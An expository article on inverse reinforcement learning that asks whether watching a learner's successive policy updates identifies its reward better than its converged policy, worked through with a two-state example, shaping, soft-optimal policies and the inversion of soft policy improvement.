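# How much a learner's successive policy updates reveal about its reward

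## Rewards, policies and what it means to identify a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer the reward it is pursuing, without seeing any rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers to infer their preferences. An engineer might similarly watch expert drivers to find a reward that would train a machine to drive as they do.

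Most work in the field starts from an agent that has finished learning. The observer assumes that the behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from some noise, and looks for a reward that would make it so. But Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem to AI researchers in 1998, asked whether one could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning", as Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) recount in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

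This would help because an agent that is still learning does things an expert never does. Guo and colleagues point out that when the agent gives up on a poor option may indicate how poor the option is. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, who gets into situations, some of them dangerous, that rarely arise once the driver has mastered it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worry instead that a method that assumes expertise will mistake exploration for preference, as when a film recommender has to infer the tastes of a user who is still sampling genres to find out what they like.

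The observed agent is here the learner. Its policy changes as it gets better at earning a reward, and the reward stays fixed throughout.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is weighted by γ^t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

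A simple example has two states, A and B. In either state the learner can stay or move to the other, and both actions always succeed. It starts in A or B with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. It earns 0 for either action in A, 1 for staying in B, and x for leaving B. The true value of x is 0.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the discounted reward the learner can expect from s onward if it follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the learner takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

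Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Averaging Q(s, a) over the policy's own action probabilities gives back V(s). The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state, counting later reward.

The uniform policy stays or leaves with equal probability in both states. Its values are 0.25 in A and 0.75 in B. In B, staying has action value 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.375 and leaving has 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so their advantages are +0.625 and −0.625. The optimal policy leaves A and always stays in B, and its values are 1 in A and 2 in B.

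The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. For the uniform policy, it is 0.5 for each of the four pairs. For the optimal policy, it is 0.5 for leaving A and 1.5 for staying in B. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that pair and adding the results gives the policy's expected return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the measure because it splits the return into a part that does not depend on the reward and a part that is linear in it. Regret is the total reward a learner has lost over time by not acting optimally from the start.

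Real agents are rarely so tidy as to pick the best action every time, and a common model gives them a reason to be random. A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The weight on the bonus is the temperature α. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α), where

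Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′)/α)]

and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The logarithm of the sum works as a smoothed maximum. Every action keeps some probability, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Economists reached the same formula by another road. In their version the agent always takes the best action, but a private random shock nudges the worth of each action each time. Kang proves that, with shocks of a suitable distribution and scale, the two models produce identical behaviour, so an observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell deliberate randomness from fluctuating taste.

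### Equivalence classes

Two rewards are equivalent, for a given kind of observation, if they would produce exactly the same observations. The rewards equivalent to the true one form its equivalence class. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats the kind of observation as a function f from rewards to data, so that R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class if and only if f(R₁) = f(R₂). An observation identifies the reward "up to" a set of changes when applying those changes to the true reward produces every member of its class and nothing else.

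A large class can be harmless if the observer wants the reward only to compute an optimal policy g(R) for the same environment. Any member of the class will then do, provided that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). An observer who wants to know what a person actually cares about has less room for error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues grade an observer's guesses by increasingly strict standards. The weakest requires only that actions chosen using the inferred reward do well under the true one. A stricter test compares the noisy policies that the two rewards induce, and the strictest compares the reward values themselves.

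In the same formalism, Russell's question is whether, for each kind of learner, the full sequence of policies leaves strictly fewer rewards indistinguishable than the converged policy alone. It can never leave more, because an observer who has seen every policy can discard all but the last, and Skalse and colleagues show in general that anything computed from an observation inherits all its ambiguities. They also prove that two sources together always distinguish more rewards than either does alone if each can separate some pair that the other cannot. This result would apply to a learner's early policies if they and the converged policy each separated a pair of rewards that the other could not.

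### Four ways to change a reward unseen

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant c > 0. It does not change which policies are optimal, because a plan that earns more than another still does after scaling. The constant must be positive because c = 0 makes all policies equally good and a negative c reverses their ranking. A soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities can reveal the scale, but only to an observer who knows the temperature. At temperature 1, such an agent with a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 takes the better option with probability 0.73. Doubling the rewards raises this probability to 0.88, but doubling the temperature as well returns it to 0.73.

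In a process that runs forever, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the comparisons between policies stay the same. They also stay the same if the process runs for a fixed number of steps. But if the agent's actions can end the process, a bonus at each step gives it a reason to keep going, so the constant may affect its behaviour. Guo and colleagues, who study repeated choices over a fixed number of rounds, remove the ambiguity about the constant by telling the observer the reward of the best option.

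Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function f of the state and add f(s) − γ · E[f(s′)] to the reward. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[f(s₀) − γf(s₁)] + γ[f(s₁) − γf(s₂)] + γ²[f(s₂) − γf(s₃)] + …

and everything cancels except f(s₀). The learner gains or loses an amount fixed by where it started, which no policy can influence. V(s) and Q(s, a) both rise by f(s), and the advantage, being their difference, does not move. This is true of every policy, including the bad ones that a learner passes through early on, and soft policy improvement turns out to ignore shaping as well. A constant is the special case in which f takes the same value, c/(1 − γ), in every state.

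In the two-state world the changes look like this:

| Reward | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B | Advantage of staying in B, uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doubled | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 added everywhere | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Shaped with f(A) = 0, f(B) = 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.625 |

In the last row, the reward for leaving B is 1 instead of 0, but no advantage of any policy has changed. A larger f(B) could make this reward arbitrarily large. The numerical distance between two rewards is therefore a poor measure of whether they differ in any way that matters, a criticism Skalse and Abate make of earlier work.

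The remaining ambiguity arises only when the reward depends on the next state as well as on the state and action. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases. A reward of 2 for reaching the first state and 0 for reaching the second has the same expectation, so a learner that maximises expected reward treats the two schemes alike. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. It causes no problem while the transition probabilities stay the same. But if the probability of reaching the first state rises to 0.9, the original scheme still gives 1 on average and the other gives 1.8. Rewards of 1 + k and 1 − k would average 1 + 0.8k, which can be any number, depending on k. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, redistribution can produce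 any expected reward.

A learner's behaviour also doesn't determine the reward in situations it never encounters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with the starting distribution and transition probabilities fixed, soft-optimal behaviour identifies a reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in cases that occur with probability zero.

### Ambiguity and error

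More data reduces estimation error but doesn't resolve any of these ambiguities. In the earlier example, a soft-optimal agent takes the better of two options with probability 0.73. An observer who knows the temperature can recover the difference between the two rewards as the logarithm of the odds. The true difference is 1, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 observed choices and about 0.023 after 10,000. But even after 10,000 choices, the observer has learned nothing about the level of the two rewards.

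Ramponi and colleagues analyze the two issues separately. They first solve the case in which the observer knows each update exactly, and then consider the case in which it must estimate the quantities involved from a finite number of recorded runs. They also note a limit specific to learners, which is that an agent makes only so many improvements before it converges, and the observer cannot ask for more.

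A wrong assumption about how behaviour arises from reward causes a different problem, because more data will only make the observer more confident in a wrong answer. Skalse and Abate find that even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A wrong discount factor can do this because the added terms in the shaping formula cancel at only one discount factor, and f can be arbitrarily large.

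### What the observer sees

Under generous assumptions, the observer sees the learner's policy parameters, the numbers (such as the weights of a neural network) that determine its action probabilities. Ramponi and colleagues start from this case and also give the observer the size of each update step. Action probabilities are slightly less informative than parameters. For example, if a policy scores each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the exponential rule, adding 5 to every score in a state changes the parameters but not the probabilities.

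Often the observer sees only states and actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes a learner that shares neither its parameters nor its rewards, though the observer knows the learner's update rule and step size. With a large batch of actions from each successive policy, the observer can estimate that policy's action probabilities in every state it reaches, and with unlimited batches it can recover them exactly. A single run is much harder to work with, because the learner may update after every action, which leaves only one sample from each policy. Guo and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both work with a single run, so their observers have to rely on assumptions about how the learner learns.

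### The unknown reward x

Suppose the observer knows three of the rewards in the two-state world, which are 0 for each action in A and 1 for staying in B. For each kind of learner, we can then ask what the observer can find out about x, the reward for leaving B. Calculations that need a temperature use 1.

Knowing three rewards removes all four ambiguities in advance. Scaling would change the reward of 1, and adding a constant would change the rewards of zero. Shaping adds 0.5 · f(A) to the reward for staying in A and 0.5 · f(B) to the reward for staying in B, so if both rewards are fixed, f must be zero in both states. Redistribution is impossible because each action leads to a single state with certainty. Any remaining uncertainty about x must therefore come from the kind of observation.

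This set-up assumes a lot, but people do sometimes have such knowledge. Kang describes the econometric practice of fixing the reward of one action in every state, and proves that for a soft-optimal policy, with the transition probabilities and discount factor known, this determines all the other rewards. The classic application is bus engine replacement, where the model includes the price of a new engine from the outset. The drawback of this set-up is that x cannot show whether a learner's progress resolves scaling or shaping, which needs a separate derivation for each learner.

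The unknown reward x affects the advantages in both states. Under the uniform policy, the advantage of staying in B is 0.625 − 0.375x. The advantage of leaving A is 0.125(1 + x), because reaching B is worth more when the reward for leaving it is higher. An observer who knew the advantage of leaving A could work out x without seeing what the learner does in B.

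## What a single converged policy reveals

An observer who starts watching after the learner has converged sees only one policy, no matter how long they watch. How much that policy reveals about the reward depends on whether the learner always takes the best action or keeps some randomness.

### A policy that always takes the best action

Suppose the learner in the two-state world ends up leaving A and staying in B without exception. Its values are 1 in A and 2 in B whatever x is, because a learner that never leaves B never collects x. If the learner left B once and then went back to its policy, it would get x immediately and 0.5 × 1 from then on. The policy is optimal only if this detour is no better than staying:

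x + 0.5 ≤ 2, so x ≤ 1.5.

The observer can rule out a reward of 1.6 for leaving B, but can't tell 1.4 from −1,000. The choice in A doesn't help, because staying there once is worth 0.5 and leaving is worth 1, and neither value depends on x.

Checking one-step detours is enough, because a policy that no one-step detour can improve is optimal. So a reward makes a deterministic policy with value V optimal if and only if

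r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s)

for every state and action, which means that no action has a positive advantage. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so only the value of the next state matters. Let R be the list of state rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the learner's policy, and P_a the matrix if it took action a everywhere. The policy's value is V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and the condition becomes

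(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, for every action a.

Setting R to zero turns the optimality condition into 0 ≥ 0, which is true. Every policy then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. The same is true of any constant reward. Ng and Russell call the existence of so many solutions "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning.

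The solutions form a cone, because if two rewards satisfy the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the same cone through occupancy measures. A reward is in the cone if the observed policy's occupancy measure earns at least as much under it as any other achievable one. They then require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which fixes the scale. But a constant reward, here 0.25 for each of the four state-action pairs, also meets that requirement, so the degeneracy remains.

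The inequalities can also be written as an explicit recipe for every compatible reward:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − slack(s, a).

V can be any function of the state, and the V terms are potential shaping. The slack is zero for the action the policy takes and zero or more for the others. It is the loss from taking an action once and then returning to the policy, which is 1.5 − x for leaving B. A deterministic policy reveals nothing about the size of the slack on the actions it avoids. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proves a version of the recipe for processes with a fixed number of steps, credits the explicit form to Metelli and colleagues (2021). With n states and k actions, the recipe has n free values of V and n(k − 1) free slacks, for a total of nk, the same as the number of values in the reward. The observer can therefore rule out a large part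 of the space of rewards, but the part that remains has as many dimensions as the whole space.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In B that margin is 1.5 − x, so the rule picks the lowest x the observer allows. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, it returns x = −1, although the true value is 0. This error does no harm if the observer only wants to reproduce the policy in the same environment. But as an estimate of what leaving B is worth to the learner, −1 reflects the rule and the chosen bounds more than anything the learner did.

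Skalse and colleagues get a slightly smaller class by assuming something about ties. Their optimal policy gives every optimal action some probability, so an action that never occurs must be strictly worse. They prove that such a policy determines the reward up to "optimality-preserving transformations". A reward R₂ is equivalent to R₁ if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

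for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ acts as the new value function. This excludes x = 1.5, because a learner indifferent between staying in B and leaving would sometimes leave. It excludes the zero reward as well, because a learner indifferent to everything would try everything. The gain is small, however. The true reward divided by a million still passes, and so does every x below 1.5.

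An observer who sees only the states and actions along the learner's path may know even less, because an optimal agent can avoid parts of the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in unvisited states can vary almost freely, as long as the actions leading there stay unattractive. Suppose the learner always started in B, and the observer knew only the reward of 1 for staying there. Then even x = 10 would be possible. If each action in A had a reward of −20, the best the learner could do from A would be to return to B at once, for a value of −20 + 0.5 × 2 = −19. Leaving B would then be worth 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, less than the 2 from staying.

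### A soft-optimal policy

Even after it converges, a soft-optimal learner sometimes takes the worse action in each state, and how often it does so measures how much worse that action is. At temperature 1 and with the true x = 0, it converges to leaving A with probability 0.586 and staying in B with probability 0.794.

To see how, define the soft value of a state as the smoothed maximum of its action values, V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α). The soft-optimal policy is then π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/α). Taking logarithms gives

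α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s).

Since Q_soft(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state, this rearranges to

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V_soft(s) − γ · E[V_soft(s′)].

The observer knows or can measure every quantity on the right except V_soft. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy gives no information about V_soft. For any function v of the state, replacing V_soft with v gives the only reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the soft value.

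The proof starts from the identity r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] = α log π(a|s) + v(s), which the constructed reward satisfies. Dividing by α, exponentiating and summing over actions turns the right side into exp(v(s)/α), because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines soft values. It is also the only solution. At the state where another solution exceeds v by the most, the equation limits the excess to γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, the excess cannot be positive. The same argument at the state where the other solution falls furthest below v shows that it is never below v, so the two are equal.

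Cao and colleagues also reach the same conclusion with a quick count. A reward for n states and k actions has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining n unknowns are the values of v, one for each state.

Two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for agents whose tastes fluctuate at random. Cao and colleagues later stated it for agents with an entropy bonus.

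In the two-state world, the known rewards are enough to pin down v. Staying in A has reward 0 and leads back to A, so

0 = log 0.414 + V_soft(A) − 0.5 · V_soft(A),

which gives V_soft(A) = 1.765. Staying in B has reward 1, and the same calculation with log 0.794 gives V_soft(B) = 2.462. The reward for leaving B is then

x = log 0.206 + 2.462 − 0.5 × 1.765,

which is 0 apart from rounding. The deterministic policy left every value up to 1.5 open.

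The explicit recipe for deterministic policies and the formula for soft-optimal ones differ in a single term. The recipe subtracts an unknown slack, while the formula adds α log π(a|s), which the observer can measure if the learner takes the inferior action often enough. At temperature 0.1, the learner would leave B about once in three million visits. An observer with data from a few thousand visits would see what looks like a deterministic policy and could infer little more than an inequality.

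Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state. If the temperature is known, the soft-optimal policy, which they call the maximum-causal-entropy policy, determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. They prove the same for the Boltzmann-rational policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(A*(s, a)/α), where A* is the action's advantage under the optimal policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent acts randomly but values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, while a soft-optimal agent takes its future randomness and the entropy bonus into account. In the Boltzmann case, the log-odds between the best action and any other, multiplied by the temperature, equal the missing slack. Because both agents try every action, seeing only trajectories instead of the policy loses much less information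 than in the deterministic case. The only additional ambiguity is in the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

The two theorems describe the same kind of ambiguity, but the two models lead to different rewards. Under the true reward, a Boltzmann-rational learner at temperature 1 would leave A with probability 0.622 and stay in B with probability 0.818, instead of 0.586 and 0.794. Because of this difference, an observer who assumes the wrong model will infer a wrong reward.

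### Choosing one reward from the class

Recent work keeps this characterisation and extends it to new settings. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) re-proves the same formula, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version for a fixed number of steps, where the reward and v may change at each step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to infinite sets of states and actions. The newer question is what an observer can do with a class of rewards that will not shrink further.

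Setting v to zero gives one convenient member, r(s, a) = α log π(a|s). In the two-state world it looks nothing like the truth:

| | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Log of the policy | −0.882 | −0.534 | −0.231 | −1.579 |

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that the log of the agent's policy, used as a reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, even policies the agent never used. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, which shifts every policy's value equally and so cancels in the difference. Averaged over the two starting states, the policy that always leaves A and stays in B is worth 1.5 under the true reward, and the uniform policy is worth 0.5. Under the log of the agent's policy,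 they are worth −0.613 and −1.613, so the difference is 1 under both rewards.

So a single soft-optimal policy is enough to rank all the alternatives correctly and show by how much they differ, but only if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Suppose the discount factor fell to zero, so that the agent cared only about its next reward. Under the true reward, it would be indifferent between the two actions in A. Under the log of the policy, it would prefer leaving by 0.348, because that difference includes some of the future value of reaching B. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect treat the value as constant across states, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

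Recovering the reward itself requires outside information. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If that policy always takes the same action in a given state, the average is the reward of that action, and knowing it is the econometric practice that Kang describes. The calculation of x above used the two staying actions as references in this way.

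Without such information, the observer has to choose a member of the class by some rule. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the average of the compatible rewards to predict behaviour in a new environment. They note that the compatible sets for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies are all unbounded, so an average exists only after someone bounds the set. They show that the obvious choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some optimal policies more probable than others before the observer has seen anything, so they build priors that avoid favouring any policy. This seems a reasonable way to choose without other evidence, but averaging adds no evidence about which reward the agent has.

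### Assumptions that one policy cannot test

All of these results take the temperature and the discount factor as given. A single policy can confirm neither.

Doubling the rewards and the temperature together leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't rule out positive scaling of the rewards, in addition to shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, gives the same warning about travel data. Researchers can use the estimated weights on time and cost to put a price on a traveller's time only after fixing the scale, and only if nothing left out of the model distorts the weights.

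The convention matters when the observer compares individuals. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, sort unlabelled trajectories into groups that differ in their rewards, their temperatures or both. They centre the rewards to remove shaping and scale them to the same overall size. For 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks, their statistical criterion favoured four rewards and three temperatures. Birds with higher fitted temperatures flew in more variable directions. But because the rewards all have the same size, any difference in the strength of the birds' preferences appears as a difference in temperature, so a stork that cares half as much about heading south would get the same label as one that is twice as erratic.

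The discount factor is no easier to check. The theorem of Cao and colleagues holds for every discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so whatever discount factor and v the observer chooses, some reward will reproduce the policy exactly. Deterministic policies have the same problem, so *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the compatible set as pairs of a reward and a discount factor. In the two-state world, the limit on x is 1 + γ, so an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 when the true value was 0.5 would put the limit at 1.9 instead of 1.5. Cao and colleagues show that a second policy for the same reward, under another discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment, can identify the reward up to a constant.

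To see how large the errors can be, take the soft-optimal probabilities of 0.586 and 0.794, and suppose the observer knows only the rewards for staying, 0 in A and 1 in B. Each row below reproduces both probabilities exactly:

| What the observer assumes | Inferred reward for leaving A | Inferred x |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, temperature 1, discount factor 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
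| Temperature 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Discount factor 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | −2.79 | 2.79 |
| Boltzmann-rational | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Each wrong row changes one assumption and keeps the others. In this example the observer can catch the mistake because it also knows that leaving A earns 0, and only the correct row gives that value. If only the temperature is in doubt, this extra reward determines it, because the inferred reward for leaving A is α − 1, which is 0 only at α = 1. The usual normalisation supplies just one known reward per state, and with that alone the observer would have no reason to prefer one row over another.

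## A learner that makes soft policy improvements

A learner with an entropy bonus can reach its soft-optimal policy by repeating one simple update. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) showed how to invert this update to infer a reward from two successive policies. In the paper's opening example, Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches his friend Alice learn a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather. Copying Alice would at best make Bob as good as she was when he stopped watching, but if he can work out what she is trying to achieve, he can practise on his own and overtake her.

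Bob needs a model of how Alice's play changes. Jacq and colleagues assume a learner whose objective includes entropy as well as reward, because most real learners keep exploring. In the simplest model, the learner computes the action values of its current policy and switches to the best action in every state, which would usually make it deterministic after one update.

### The update

For any policy π, optimal or not, the soft values count the entropy bonus along with the reward:

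Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

From here on, Q and V always include the bonus. A soft policy improvement replaces the old policy π₁ with

π₂(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Q belongs to π₁ and Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/α) over the actions. The soft-optimal policy is the only policy that this update leaves unchanged. The same update is the theoretical basis of soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

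Suppose the learner in the two-state world starts from the uniform policy, at temperature 1. Without the entropy bonus, its values are 0.25 in A and 0.75 in B. Each 50–50 choice has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693. With a discount factor of 0.5, the bonus adds 0.693/(1 − 0.5) = 1.386 to both values, giving 1.636 and 2.136. In A, staying is then worth 0.5 × 1.636 = 0.818 and leaving is worth 0.5 × 2.136 = 1.068. In B, staying is worth 1 + 1.068 = 2.068 and leaving is worth 0.818. Under the exponential rule, the next policy leaves A with probability 0.562 and stays in B with probability 0.777.

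### Shaping leaves every update unchanged

Jacq and colleagues first prove a lemma about shaping. Take any policy π, any two rewards r and r̃, and any function g of the state. Then

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + g(s) − γ · E[g(s′)]

for every state and action if and only if the soft action values of π under the two rewards satisfy

Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + g(s).

To get from the rewards to the values, start from the equation that defines Q:

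Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Σ π(a′|s′)(Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′))].

Add g(s) to both sides, then add and subtract γ · E[g(s′)] on the right. The right side becomes

r̃(s, a) + γ · E[Σ π(a′|s′)(Q(s′, a′) + g(s′) − α log π(a′|s′))],

so Q + g satisfies the equation that defines Q̃. Because γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, and Q̃ must equal Q + g. For the other direction, subtract the equation for Q from the one for Q̃. The entropy terms cancel, which leaves r̃(s, a) − r(s, a) = g(s) − γ · E[g(s′)].

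Shaping therefore cannot affect a soft policy improvement. Adding g(s) to every action value in a state multiplies each exp(Q/α) and their sum Z(s) by the same factor, exp(g(s)/α), so the action probabilities don't change. Two learners that start from the same policy, one with the original reward and one with the shaped reward, will make identical updates throughout learning. They also converge to the same soft-optimal policy, since it is the only policy that their shared update leaves unchanged.

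### Inverting one update

Now suppose the observer knows π₁ and π₂ exactly, along with the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Taking logarithms of the update gives

α log π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) − α log Z(s).

The last term depends only on the state. Call it f(s) = −α log Z(s). By the lemma, α log π₂ is the soft action value of π₁ under the shaped reward r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + f(s) − γ · E[f(s′)]. It therefore satisfies the defining equation for that reward:

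α log π₂(a|s) = r̃(s, a) + γ · E[Σ π₁(a′|s′)(α log π₂(a′|s′) − α log π₁(a′|s′))].

The sum is −α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π₁‖π₂) at the next state. This is the average of log(π₁/π₂) over the old policy's actions, and it is zero only when the two policies agree there. Rearranging gives the inversion formula:

r̃(s, a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))].

The proof in the paper's appendix omits the temperature inside the exponential and in front of log Z, but the final formula is correct.

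In the example, the divergence between the uniform policy and the next one is 0.008 in A and 0.184 in B. The recovered reward for leaving A is log 0.562 + 0.5 × 0.184 = −0.484. The same calculation for the other three actions gives:

| | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovered reward | −0.822 | −0.484 | −0.160 | −1.498 |
| Shaping term | 0.5 · f(A) | f(A) − 0.5 · f(B) | 0.5 · f(B) | f(B) − 0.5 · f(A) |

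The values f(A) = −1.644 and f(B) = −2.320 account for all four differences between the two rewards, even though the rewards look unrelated. The shaping term for leaving B is −2.320 + 0.822 = −1.498.

An observer who knows the rewards for staying can find f from the first and third columns, and then calculate x = −1.498 + 2.320 − 0.822 = 0. An observer who knows all three other rewards needs only the learner's behaviour in A to find x. The action value of leaving A exceeds that of staying by 0.25(1 + x), and the observed log-odds are log(0.562/0.438) = 0.25, so x = 0.

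The divergence term corrects for the learner not having converged. If π₁ and π₂ are equal, the term is zero and the formula gives α log π, the convenient member of the class of rewards for a converged policy. An observer who mistook π₂ for a converged policy would omit the correction. If the rewards for staying are fixed at 0 and 1, this observer would infer rewards of 0.18 for leaving B and −0.18 for leaving A, although both true rewards are 0.

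### Further updates do not shrink the class

Any other reward that turns π₁ into π₂ must also give π₁ soft action values that differ from α log π₂ only by a function of the state. By the lemma, that reward differs from r̃ only by potential shaping. So one exact update determines the reward up to potential shaping, just as a single soft-optimal policy does. Every later update leaves the same class of possible rewards, so observing all of the learner's updates narrows down the reward no further than observing the converged policy alone.

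An observer can infer as much about the reward from two policies at the very start of learning as from the final policy, provided that it knows those two policies exactly. It therefore doesn't have to wait for the learner to converge, which could matter if convergence takes years or if the observer has to cooperate or compete with the learner in the meantime.

A learner that makes full soft improvements may get close to the soft-optimal policy quickly anyway. In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on the distance from that policy, measured in log probabilities, that shrinks by a factor of γ with each update. Convergence is even faster near the optimum. In the two-state world, the largest error in the log probabilities is 0.077 after the first update and 0.0002 after the second, when the policy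 matches the soft-optimal one to three decimal places.

### Testing the model with a third policy

For any two policies π₁ and π₂ that give every action some probability, the inversion formula returns a reward under which a soft improvement of π₁ gives exactly π₂. This holds whether or not a learner produced the policies by soft improvement, so two policies can never contradict the model. Suppose an observer saw the example in reverse, with the learner moving from the better policy back to the uniform one. The formula would return four rewards between −0.69 and −0.61, which describe a learner whose objective is almost entirely entropy. These rewards would fit the reversed update exactly, even though the learner's actual reward favors being in B.

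An observer who sees a third policy can test its inference. It infers a reward from the first update, uses that reward to predict the second, and compares the prediction with what the learner does. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) proposes this check for agents that infer one another's rewards as they learn. Equivalently, the observer can infer a reward from each update and check whether the two rewards differ only by shaping.

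For example, suppose the observer wrongly believes that the discount factor is 0.9. A single policy could never expose the mistake. To compare two updates, the observer needs a quantity that shaping cannot change, such as

C = r(A, leave) − [r(A, stay) − γ · r(B, stay)] / (1 − γ).

Shaping adds f(A) − γf(B) to the first term. It adds (1 − γ)f(A) to the reward for staying in A and (1 − γ)f(B) to the reward for staying in B, so the second term subtracts the same amount again. The observer computes C from the reward recovered at each update:

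| Assumed discount factor | C from the first update | C from the second update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 6.21 |

No single reward can have both C = 7.00 and C = 6.21, so the observer can reject the assumed value of 0.9. If the rewards for staying are set to 0 and 1, the first update implies a reward of −2.00 for leaving A, and the second implies −2.79. The converged policy also implies −2.79 when 0.9 is assumed.

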